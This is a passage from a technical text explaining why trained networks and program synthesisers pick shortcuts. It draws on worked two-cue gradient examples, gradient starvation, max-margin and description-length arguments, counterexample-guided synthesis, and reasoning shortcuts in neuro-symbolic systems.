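The same experiments can be run on networks that learn or write programs. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that involves combining lookup tables. A few of the networks generalised well to new combinations, so the training procedure could find the intended solution, but most failed to generalise.

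In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) trained networks to write short arithmetic programs from examples. Each program takes a number x and applies up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine or square root. They enumerated about 7 million of these programs. For each task, a network received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a program that reproduced them.

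Because they had the complete list, they could measure how far each test program was from the training programs. They compared either the structure of the code or the shape of the graph it produces. For each measure, they trained networks on programs from the central 80% of the space and tested them on new programs from either the same region or the outer 20%. The table gives the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

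| What was unfamiliar | Familiar region | Outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (shape of the graph) | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure of the code | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The networks had no extra trouble with unfamiliar behaviour, but unfamiliar structure lowered their success rate by about 30%. These results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of half a percentage point or less. As with BERT and passive sentences, every run shares this weakness.

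The choice of training programs mattered more than the seed. Networks trained on a set chosen for its variety of behaviour solved 30.5% of new tasks chosen in the same way, but only about 10% of tasks from the other two test sets. Networks trained on a set that was varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19% of the tasks in each test set. Choosing by i.i.d. score alone would have favoured the first training set, which did worst on the other tests.

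Larger networks did better everywhere, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as computing power increased. These networks had at most eight layers and had to answer without any intermediate reasoning, so the trend may not apply to current coding models. Unfamiliar structures may also be inherently harder, for instance because the programs are longer. Voigt and colleagues did not train a comparison network on the outer region, which would have helped separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

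The networks failed because they did not find a program that fits the examples, so it would also be misleading to call these failures shortcuts. With 1,000 examples per task, a wrong program has little chance of fitting them all. Flash Fill has a different problem, which is that far too many programs fit its examples. A synthesiser can detect a program that doesn't fit by running it on the examples it already has, and can then discard it and try again.

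## The mathematics of why gradient training favours easy cues

The planted-cue experiments show that networks often rely on whichever cue is easiest to extract, even when another is more reliable. Gradient descent can produce this preference even in a two-weight model small enough to solve by hand.

### Two cues and two weights

Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core cue c always equals y. The shortcut cue s is three times as large but less reliable, since it equals 3y in 95% of examples and −3y in the other 5%. The model computes

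f = ac + bs

and answers with the sign of f. Both weights start at zero, and training lowers the squared loss, which is half the average of (f − y)².

On average c² is 1, s² is 9, and the products cs and sy are both 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7. With small steps, gradient descent therefore changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = 1 − a − 2.7b

db/dt = 2.7 − 2.7a − 9b

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

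A first step of size η sets a to η and b to 2.7η. The core cue then contributes η to the output, while the shortcut contributes 3 × 2.7η = 8.1η, about eight times as much. The shortcut's size counts twice because a large input produces a large gradient and then multiplies the resulting weight.

Yet the best solution ignores the shortcut. Both rates are zero only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the model will get there if training continues for long enough. Its remaining distance from that point is a mixture of two patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate λ. The two rates solve

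(1 − λ)(9 − λ) − 2.7² = 0

which gives 9.83 and 0.174. The weights at time t are then

a = 1 − 0.086e^(−9.83t) − 0.914e^(−0.174t)

b = 0.280(e^(−0.174t) − e^(−9.83t))

The table follows an example whose correct label is +1, so a positive output is a right answer.

| Time t | Core contribution (a) | Shortcut contribution (3b) | Output when cues agree | Output when cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
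| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 | −0.47 |
| 3.23 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The fast pattern has a time constant of 1/9.83, or about 0.1. The conflicting cases stay wrong until t = 3.23, roughly 32 times as long, which is about 320 steps at a step size of 0.01. The loss has fallen by 87% at t = 0.5, but accuracy stays at 95% until the model classifies the conflicting cases correctly.

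The 95% correlation alone does not cause this delay. If the shortcut kept its reliability but were the same size as the core cue, the output on conflicting cases would be 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is positive from the first step.

In this model the shortcut is only a phase. Trained networks often keep their shortcuts, so something else must make the preference last.

### Gradient starvation

One candidate, already visible in the equations, is that the shortcut removes most of the error that pushes a upwards. The growth rate of a falls from 1 at the start to 0.15 by t = 0.5, even though the core cue is as informative as before.

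Now suppose that the shortcut matches the label in every training example. The weights move to a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 and stop, because the output is exactly right on all the training data and the gradient is zero. The shortcut supplies 90% of the output. On a new case where the cues conflict, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and further training on the same data will not change it.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their version, features that occur often slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For two labels, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = yf is the margin. The margin is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the output moves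 further to the correct side. Each example's contribution to the gradient carries the factor

1/(1 + e^m)

which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once a shortcut has given an example a margin of 4, that example pushes the other weights only about 1/28 as hard as it did at the start.

Pezeshki and colleagues define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger lowers the fully trained network's response to j. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one under three main assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights, there are two classes, and only two features interact, with a small overlap between them.

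They also demonstrated it in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescents of points. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

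Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can fit every page by following the arrows. They consider learning the arrows harmless if the network also learns chess, but gradient starvation removes the training signal for learning chess.

### What the margin has to do with it

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep lowering it by making the weights larger. For a linear model whose training data a straight boundary can separate, the direction of the weights provably approaches that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest norm of any weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

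On the two-cue data, the max-margin solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the shortcut no weight. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that this makes it puzzling that classifiers usually rely on shortcuts. They identify two ways a linear classifier can still end up using the shortcut.

The simpler one is that training stops too soon. They prove that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core cue's contribution shrinks only as fast as 1/ln t, and more slowly still when the shortcut is more reliable. On the two-cue data, under the closely related exponential loss, e^(−m), the shortcut's contribution settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47, while the core cue's grows roughly as ln t. The shortcut's contribution is a fifth of the core cue's after about 3,600 units of training time, and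 a tenth after about 5.7 million. By then the model gets all the training cases right, but the remaining weight on the shortcut can still cause mistakes on new cases where the shortcut is unusually strong.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in real networks. Their first training set had two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed, so the shortcut did not predict the label. For the second set, they duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which boundaries separate the data, or by what margin, but networks trained on the second set relied more on the shortcut. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

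Their other explanation applies even to the max-margin solution itself. Real images vary, and Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger training set. If a shortcut handles the majority of the examples, the classifier needs the core features only for the small minority where the shortcut fails, and that takes much smaller weights. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. With a shortcut of size 1, they prove that the max-margin solution gives it a weight of at least

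1 − 2√r

For example, if r is 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5. As the shortcut becomes more reliable, the minority shrinks, r falls, and the classifier relies more on the shortcut.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show a similar trade in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a setting close to the worked model. Their linear classifier received 300 inputs: a core cue of size 1 that always matched the label, a shortcut of size 10 that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. They trained it on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was 100% on that data but below 40% on the test data, worse than guessing.

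Because the shortcut is so large, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core cue. The classifier can then memorise the exceptions from their noise, because the boost an exception gets from its own noise grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the side effects on other examples grow only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution therefore relies more on the shortcut than on the core cue if the exceptions are few enough, the noise inputs numerous enough and the shortcut large enough. The model had fewer weights than examples, so it did not need the spare capacity of a modern network.

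They attribute this to the max-margin preference, which allows some examples to have much larger margins than others. They prove that if every training example must have exactly the same margin, and there are fewer inputs than examples, the only linear solution uses the core cue alone. Squared loss imposes this condition when the core cue is perfect, because it penalises an output of 3 as well as an output of 0 when the label is 1, which is why the worked model ended with the right rule.

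### Shortcuts that survive margin control

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, from February 2026, argues that the margin cannot be the whole explanation. It uses a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. The error then splits into independent patterns, and under squared loss the pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. The two rates in the worked model, 9.83 and 0.174, are the eigenvalues of its kernel.

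The paper analyses linear networks on data that form blurred clusters, most of which follow the shortcut. Directions associated with the bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training has finished, even with squared loss. If the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight for a cluster that holds a share π of the data, at distance d from the origin, has size

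πd/(V + πd²)

where V is the average variance within clusters. When V is zero, this is 1/d for every cluster, and the cluster's share makes no difference. With d = 1 and V = 0.5, a cluster holding 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one holding 10% gets 0.17.

Adding random error to both cues in the two-cue model has a similar effect. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sign of the core cue is still right 97.7% of the time, against 95% for the shortcut. The average of c² rises to 1.25 and that of s² to 9.25, and the best weights under squared loss become a = 0.46 and b = 0.16. On a typical conflicting case, the core cue contributes 0.459 and the shortcut 0.474 in the opposite direction, so the prediction narrowly follows the less reliable cue. More training won't change this, because these weights already minimise the loss.

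Some remedies for shortcut learning penalise large margins. The paper proves that as such a penalty becomes very strong, the balance between features under cross-entropy approaches the balance under squared loss, where the shortcut can still dominate. This doesn't contradict Puli and colleagues, who assumed an intended cue with no error. Which account applies depends on how cleanly that cue appears in the input, and it is seldom very clean in photographs or medical scans.

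The evidence from larger networks is weaker. On Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a ResNet-18's kernel matched the shortcut labels better than the true labels. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels based on the trained network's predictions, so a good match is not very surprising.

### A game between training examples

These theories mostly treat training as a smooth flow that uses all the data at once. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) examines what difference the batches make.

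Li and colleagues model each training example as a player with two strategies. The core strategy mainly updates a part of the network that detects the core feature, and the shortcut strategy mainly updates a part that detects the shortcut. An example's payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch by mistake. The two stable outcomes are for all examples to use the core strategy or for all to use the shortcut strategy. Li and colleagues focus on the case where the core strategy gives a higher payoff if every example uses it, but the shortcut strategy is safer in a mixed population.

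Training on the full dataset provably settles on the shortcut, while training on random batches settles on the core feature. Roughly, this is because some batches happen to contain mostly core-strategy examples, which then have their full combined effect.

The analysis depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that separate core and shortcut subnetworks already exist, and that the two strategies push at right angles to each other with equal strength. The favourable result also assumes that the core strategy already has the higher payoff when all examples share it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their random grouping only approximates real batches.

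They tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. The examples' gradients still separated by colour after full-batch training, but by digit class after training in batches of 128. Accuracy on an i.i.d. test was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128, although little about shortcuts can be inferred from that gap. They also report that smaller batches reduced a direct measure of shortcut reliance, and that random noise in the pictures increased it.

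Small batches may therefore help, but they can't be enough, since most of the networks in which researchers have found shortcuts were trained with small batches. Li and colleagues note that a network that learns too much of the shortcut early on may be unable to recover.

### Is the optimiser responsible at all?

In a rival account, gradient descent matters less than how a network's weights map to functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Even an unbiased optimiser would return the functions with more settings more often.

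Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, credit Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) with some of the early evidence for this. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) an estimate of its complexity, such as the length of a compressed description of its outputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues apply an approximate upper bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−AK(f) + B)

where A is positive and neither A nor B depends on f. If A is 1, an extra 20 bits of complexity lowers the ceiling about a millionfold. The bound says that complex functions must be rare, but it does not say that every simple function is common.

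Suppose we draw random weights and keep only those that fit the training data. If a shortcut and the intended solution both fit, the ratio of their probabilities is still P(shortcut)/P(intended). More data changes that ratio only if it contains an example that rules one of them out. Mingard and colleagues (2021 and 2025) argue that stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately like this sampling, and that the functions it finds therefore depend more on P(f) than on any special property of the optimiser.

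Madhow and Wang explain some of the imbalance. A large network can compute the same function as a small one when its extra units are switched off, and the weights leading out of a switched-off unit can then take any value. If m weights are free and each has q possible values, q^m settings compute the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) used this counting argument for weights restricted to a fixed list of values, and Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights in deep networks.

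Their result concerns a network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could also produce the labels, the large network's error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD/n

ignoring constants and logarithms. The rate depends partly on the small network, so choosing an unnecessarily large architecture costs fairly little. A version of the result holds even when some of the training labels are wrong.

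Nobody could train a real network by this procedure, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge, but it isolates what the architecture contributes. The error rate refers to new data from the training distribution, so a small network that explains the labels using a shortcut would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that implements the intended solution.

### Guessing the weights

Researchers can test the rival account with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. This is practical only for tiny problems, since matching 20 binary labels would take about a million draws if each label were guessed by coin toss.

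*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results so far. Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that small networks found by guessing generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better. Peleg and Hein replied that the comparison was confounded. In their own experiments, guessing did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

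Alexander and colleagues then answered the question for one simplified problem, in which a model must reconstruct a large table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The true table has low rank, which means a few patterns generate all of it. The model represents the table as a product of several matrices, much like a neural network without nonlinear units. They prove that guessing gets worse as the matrices become wider, until it does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Gradient descent still works in that case, so its own bias is necessary there. But they also prove that guessing improves as the number of matrices grows, and becomes perfect in the limit.

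Both results have an intuitive explanation. A product of a few very wide random matrices looks like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured entries don't help predict the rest. When many random matrices are multiplied, the product is close to a table with a single underlying pattern, so depth biases the network toward simple tables even before training.

The two-cue model gives a similarly mixed result. When the shortcut is perfect in training, any weights with a + 3b = 1 fit the data. Gradient descent from zero always reaches a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which gets every conflicting case wrong. If we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep the pairs that fit, about 66% of them get the conflicting cases wrong. So even without gradient descent, the sizes of the cues make reliance on the shortcut more likely than not, and gradient descent from zero makes it certain.

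Neither the architecture nor the optimiser seems likely to be the main source of the bias in all networks. The theorems supporting each explanation cover different idealised cases, and the relative contributions of the two can change with a network's width or depth. The answer still matters to an engineer worried about shortcuts, because if most of the bias comes from the architecture, a better optimiser will not remove it.

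### The same bias, useful and harmful

Large networks can memorise random labels, so a preference for simple functions is a leading explanation of why they generalise. The same preference is also a cause of the shortcuts discussed in this section.

The worked model's equations contain the sizes of the cues and their correlations with the label, but nothing that identifies which cue the designer intended, so the arithmetic is the same whichever it is. If the large cue is the intended one and its 5% of exceptions are labelling errors, the small cue, which matches every label, might be a trace left by whatever process produced the errors. A model that learns the large cue quickly and takes 32 times as long to fit the exceptions would then be doing what its designer wants, and stopping training early would be good practice.

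Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation helps when the dominant features also work on the test data, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting. But if the dominant features stop working, the network has no other features to use.

Designers have some control over the bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with random, untrained weights and found that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as the ReLU, a common unit that passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Other kinds of unit can favour more complex functions.

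Teney and colleagues went further in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) and searched for the best unit for each task. On image classification, the best units were almost identical to the standard choices. On several other kinds of problem, including some with shortcuts, units that favoured more complex functions did better. But if the search selects units by their score on an i.i.d. test that the shortcut also passes, it gives the intended solution no advantage over the shortcut.

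## The mathematics of choosing among programs that fit

Researchers have to infer a neural network's inductive bias from its architecture and training, but a program synthesiser's is easier to see because its designer chose the language and the search order. Both need some bias, because examples alone cannot single out one of the programs that fit them.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Mitchell (1980) argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner guided only by consistency with its examples has no basis for classifying new cases. For example, a program that reads three bits and returns 0 or 1 has eight possible inputs, so it could compute any of 2⁸ = 256 functions. Five examples leave 2³ = 8 functions that fit. For each of the three remaining inputs, four of these functions return 0 and four return 1, so a vote among them is tied. A sixth example leaves four functions,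 but the vote on each of the last two inputs is still tied.

Counting program texts instead of functions usually breaks the tie, because some functions can be written as many more programs than others. The language's designer therefore introduces a bias toward those functions.

### How one example leaves millions of programs

Version space algebra stores the alternatives for each part of a program separately, so if a program has ten independent parts with 100 options each, 1,000 entries can represent all 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible programs.

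Gulwani and colleagues say that millions of Flash Fill programs may fit the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J." We can count the programs that fit exactly in a simplified language, where a program builds its output by joining pieces end to end. Each piece is either a constant or, if the same characters appear in the input, a copy from the input. We assume there are ten ways to describe where to copy each piece from.

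The output has nine characters, so it has 45 possible pieces. Of these, 17 also appear in the input: the space, the "J", and the 15 pieces of "Smith". The synthesiser therefore stores 45 constants and 170 ways of copying, a total of 215 entries, which combine into 36,827,136 programs.

Given a second example, the synthesiser keeps only the options that fit both examples. If this cuts each of ten independent lists from 100 options to ten, the number of programs falls from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰, which is still ten billion.

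### How many examples would be enough?

With enough random examples, it hardly matters which fitting program a synthesiser picks. Let H be a finite set of programs that includes a correct one. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such program in H passes is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

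m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

For programs of up to 40 bits, |H| is just under 2⁴¹ and ln|H| is about 28.4. To guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, the Occam bound requires (28.4 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 660 examples. Each extra bit of program length adds about 14 examples.

A Flash Fill user gives one or two examples. With fewer than 34 examples, the bound does not rule out a program that is wrong on every new input. The bound holds for even the worst possible choice from the version space, so a synthesiser with a good bias can succeed with far fewer examples. When Flash Fill succeeds after one example, it must be mostly because of its language and how it ranks programs.

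The bound applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the examples. If every entry in the bibliography task ended with its year, adding a million more such rows would not remove the program "last number" from the version space.

Because the bound grows with program length, a synthesiser that returns short programs needs fewer examples. Finding the shortest program can be slow, but *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) applies a 1987 result by Blumer and colleagues that also covers somewhat longer programs. The program's length may grow polynomially with the length of the smallest program that fits, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of examples, because a program that grows as fast as the number of examples may just be storing them.

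Ji and colleagues prove that Eusolver, a leading synthesiser, does not meet this condition. In one illustration, the intended program returns x + 1, y + 1 or z + 1, depending on the input. Given nine examples, Eusolver would instead choose the constants from −1 to 5, one for each output that occurs, because a constant is shorter than a sum. In one extreme case, Eusolver needed 393 examples to find the correct program, while their own tool, PolyGen, needed ten. On problems that both tools could solve, Eusolver and a related synthesiser needed between 1.12 and 2.42 times as many examples as PolyGen.

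### When a checker supplies the examples

Engineers sometimes have a complete logical specification instead of a few examples. A computer can then check any proposed program, and the synthesiser can collect examples as it goes. This is counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. The learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far. At the start there are none.
2. The checker tries to prove that the program meets the specification. If it succeeds, the search ends.
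3. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample: an input on which the program is wrong, with an acceptable output.
4. The learner adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again.

If the specification captures everything the user wants, the checker will reject every shortcut, but each rejection requires another round. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) defines the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the grammar that fit the current examples but violate the specification. Enlarging the grammar cannot reduce this number, because the larger grammar still contains every wrong candidate from the smaller one.

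The main example is a short program with a loop. It starts with whole numbers m and n, where 0 ≤ m ≤ n, and sets x = 0 and y = m. While x is less than n, the loop adds 1 to x, then adds 1 to y if x is now greater than m. The task is to prove that y equals n when the loop ends.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop, stays true after every pass, and guarantees the result when the loop stops. Here y stays at m until x reaches m, and then both increase together, so y is always the larger of m and x. Padhi and colleagues used a tool called LoopInvGen to search for an invariant in six grammars, each extending the one before.

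| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | failed | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

LoopInvGen found the same invariant with Polyhedra and Peano, but needed 31 more rounds with Peano. Before finding it with Peano, LoopInvGen proposed expressions with conditions such as x²y > 1, which fitted the examples but had little to do with the loop.

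Most slowdowns occurred because the tool had more programs to search. Padhi and colleagues ran LoopInvGen on 180 problems and compared pairs of successful runs that used different grammars. The richer grammar was slower in 65% of these pairs. In 67% of the slower cases, the number of rounds did not change, so the extra time came from the larger search. The number of rounds fell in 6% of the slower cases and rose in 27%. This suggests that overfitting contributed to about a quarter of the slowdowns, although the comparison leaves out failed runs, where overfitting may have had a larger effect.

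### Why no learner can avoid the problem

Padhi and colleagues also prove "no-free-lunch" theorems for this kind of search. Functions of three bits illustrate the argument. Each counterexample pairs one of eight inputs with one of two outputs. There is one empty sequence of counterexamples, 8 × 2 = 16 sequences of length one, and 16 × 7 × 2 = 224 of length two.

A deterministic learner proposes one program after each sequence of counterexamples, so with at most two counterexamples it can propose no more than 1 + 16 + 224 = 241 different functions. If the grammar can express all 256, this learner needs a third counterexample to reach at least 15 of them, even if the checker always chooses the most helpful counterexamples. Another learner could propose one of those functions first, but it would miss others.

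In general, let there be X possible inputs and Y possible outputs. For every learner, some solvable problem needs more than m counterexamples if the grammar can express more than

1 + XY + X(X − 1)Y² + …

functions, where the sum continues up to the term in Y^m.

Padhi and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many inputs, but this version requires a grammar that can express uncountably many functions. No ordinary programming language can do this, because its programs are finite texts that can be listed one after another, so only the finite version applies in practice.

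### Two ways to use a large grammar

A small grammar makes overfitting less likely but may not contain a solution. Long and Rinard found a similar trade-off when they enlarged the search space for software patches. Padhi and colleagues propose two ways to get some of the benefits of both small and large grammars.

The first, PLearn, runs a separate copy of the synthesiser for each grammar, from the smallest up to the one the user asked for, and returns the first solution any copy finds. In tests with five synthesisers, failures without PLearn first fell and then rose as the grammars grew. With PLearn, each synthesiser failed less often with a given grammar, and failures tended to keep falling as the grammars grew. The drawback is that using six grammars requires running six copies of the synthesiser.

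The second remedy, hybrid enumeration, needs only one search. It goes through the combinations of grammar and program size, starting with those estimated to contain the fewest programs. The estimate is the number of building blocks in the grammar raised to the power of the size, so 10 building blocks at size 2 (100) come before 5 building blocks at size 3 (125). The search builds each expression only once and reuses small expressions as parts of larger ones.

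Hybrid enumeration hardly changed LoopInvGen's median running time, while PLearn used up to 5.5 times as much total computing time with the richest grammar. LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds. The winning version of the tool had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds, and no entrant had solved the two extra problems.

Padhi and colleagues point out that these results do not apply directly to programming by example. When the examples are the whole specification, every program that fits them counts as correct, so a checker cannot reject a shortcut.

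### Preferring the shortest program

Without a checker, the synthesiser needs another criterion for choosing between programs, and the most common is length. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of prediction that keeps every program that fits the data and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight.

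The minimum description length principle selects the program that minimises the number of bits needed to write down the program plus the number needed to record its errors. If a shortcut is right on 95% of 1,000 training examples, recording which 50 are exceptions takes about 280 bits. The principle therefore favours an intended rule that fits perfectly, unless that rule is more than about 280 bits longer than the shortcut. With 10,000 examples at the same accuracy, the exceptions would take about 2,860 bits, so more data makes the shortcut less attractive.

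If the shortcut fits every example, there are no exceptions to record, so the choice between the two programs depends only on their lengths. More data of the same kind will not change those lengths.

Those lengths depend on the language. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another if we add an interpreter, so the shortest programs for a task in the two languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. With enough data, listing exceptions takes far more bits than this difference. But when two programs both fit all the data, which one is shorter can still depend on the language, however much data there is. For instance, a language with a built-in operation for finding years could remove the advantage that "first number" has in the bibliography task.

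No algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data in a general-purpose language, so synthesisers in practice use restricted languages or accept short programs that may not be the shortest.

### Short programs inside networks

Chatterjee and Sudijono apply minimum description length to neural networks in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2025). They define a small programming language with loops, conditions and simple arithmetic, and show how to convert any program in it into a network of ReLU units. A loop becomes a block of repeated layers, so the network has a short description if the notation allows "repeat this k times". For a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B, the description length is at most proportional to L³V² ln B.

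Their proof then resembles the Occam bound. The number of networks with descriptions of a given length or less is limited, and a network that often disagrees with the program is unlikely to match it on many random examples. If we take the network with the shortest description that fits n examples, its average error on new ones is at most

CL³V² ln B/n

where C is a fixed constant.

For example, an 11-statement program with nine variables can test whether a number up to N is prime. Given enough labelled numbers, the network with the shortest description would learn to recognise primes, although nobody designed it to. But it might need a great many. For N = 1 billion, always answering "not prime" is wrong only about 5% of the time. The bound guarantees a lower error only after about 90 million × C examples, and Chatterjee and Sudijono do not give the value of C.

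Like Madhow and Wang's theorem, this one covers only new data from the training distribution, so it does not rule out shortcuts. It also assumes that someone can find the network with the shortest description, which engineers have no practical way to do. Gradient descent may be biased towards simple functions, but the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds this network. This gap matters for the claim that deep learning is a form of program search.

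### Right answers with the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic predictors combine a neural network with rules written by people. The network converts raw input into concepts, such as the digits in a picture, and the rules compute the answer from those concepts. Training usually checks only the final answer, so several ways of assigning the concepts may fit the training data.

The simplest example uses the XOR rule, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network receives a picture of each bit and uses the same reader for both. There are four possible readers: one reads 0 and 1 correctly, one swaps them, one always outputs 0, and one always outputs 1. The last two fail whenever the bits differ. The correct and swapped readers both fit every label, even if the training data contain every possible pair.

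Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call the swapped reader a reasoning shortcut. It fits the training labels as well as possible, but its concepts do not have their intended meanings. Unlike the shortcuts discussed so far, it may leave the system's answers right on every possible input. It fails when someone reuses its concepts with different rules.

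One of their examples is a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop the car whenever it should stop. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians.

### Counting reasoning shortcuts

Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the network's reading of it, and β the rule that computes the label. A reading fits if

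β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. One such reading is correct, and the rest are reasoning shortcuts.

If the network can read the two XOR bits jointly, it can map each of the four combinations to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. Both 00 and 11 give label 0, so the network can read each as either one and still fit the labels. The same is true of 01 and 10, which give label 1. So 2² × 2² = 16 readings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that share a label contribute a factor of M^M. In three-bit parity, four combinations share each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit.

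Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems on three-bit parity, with every combination of bits in the training data. They collected 30 well-trained runs of each system, and every run had learned a shortcut. When they made the systems process each bit separately, no run learned one. If the same network reads all three bits, it cannot swap 0 and 1 and still fit the training data, because flipping three bits reverses their parity.

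Gaps in the training data create more shortcuts. A system that adds handwritten digits and has seen only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data would rule out every reading of the four digits except the correct one.

### When only the intended reading fits

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), collects several conditions under which training on labels must recover the intended concepts. The most direct condition is that exactly one reading fits. This count includes only readings that assign one combination of concepts to each input, but a network can also spread its confidence over several combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved that a count of one rules out these mixed readings too, provided that spreading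 confidence over combinations with different labels always lowers the system's confidence in its answer.

Wang and colleagues (2023) studied systems that use the same reader for every part of the input. Their condition is that when all parts have the same value, the rule must give a different label for each value. XOR fails because 00 and 11 both give 0, while addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all differ. If a rule for k parts passes, a small label error R limits the concept error to roughly R^(1/k), up to a constant factor. With two parts, a label error of 1% could still accompany a concept error of around 10%. The training data must also contain enough combinations. Addition passes the test, but the two sums above still leave four digits undetermined.

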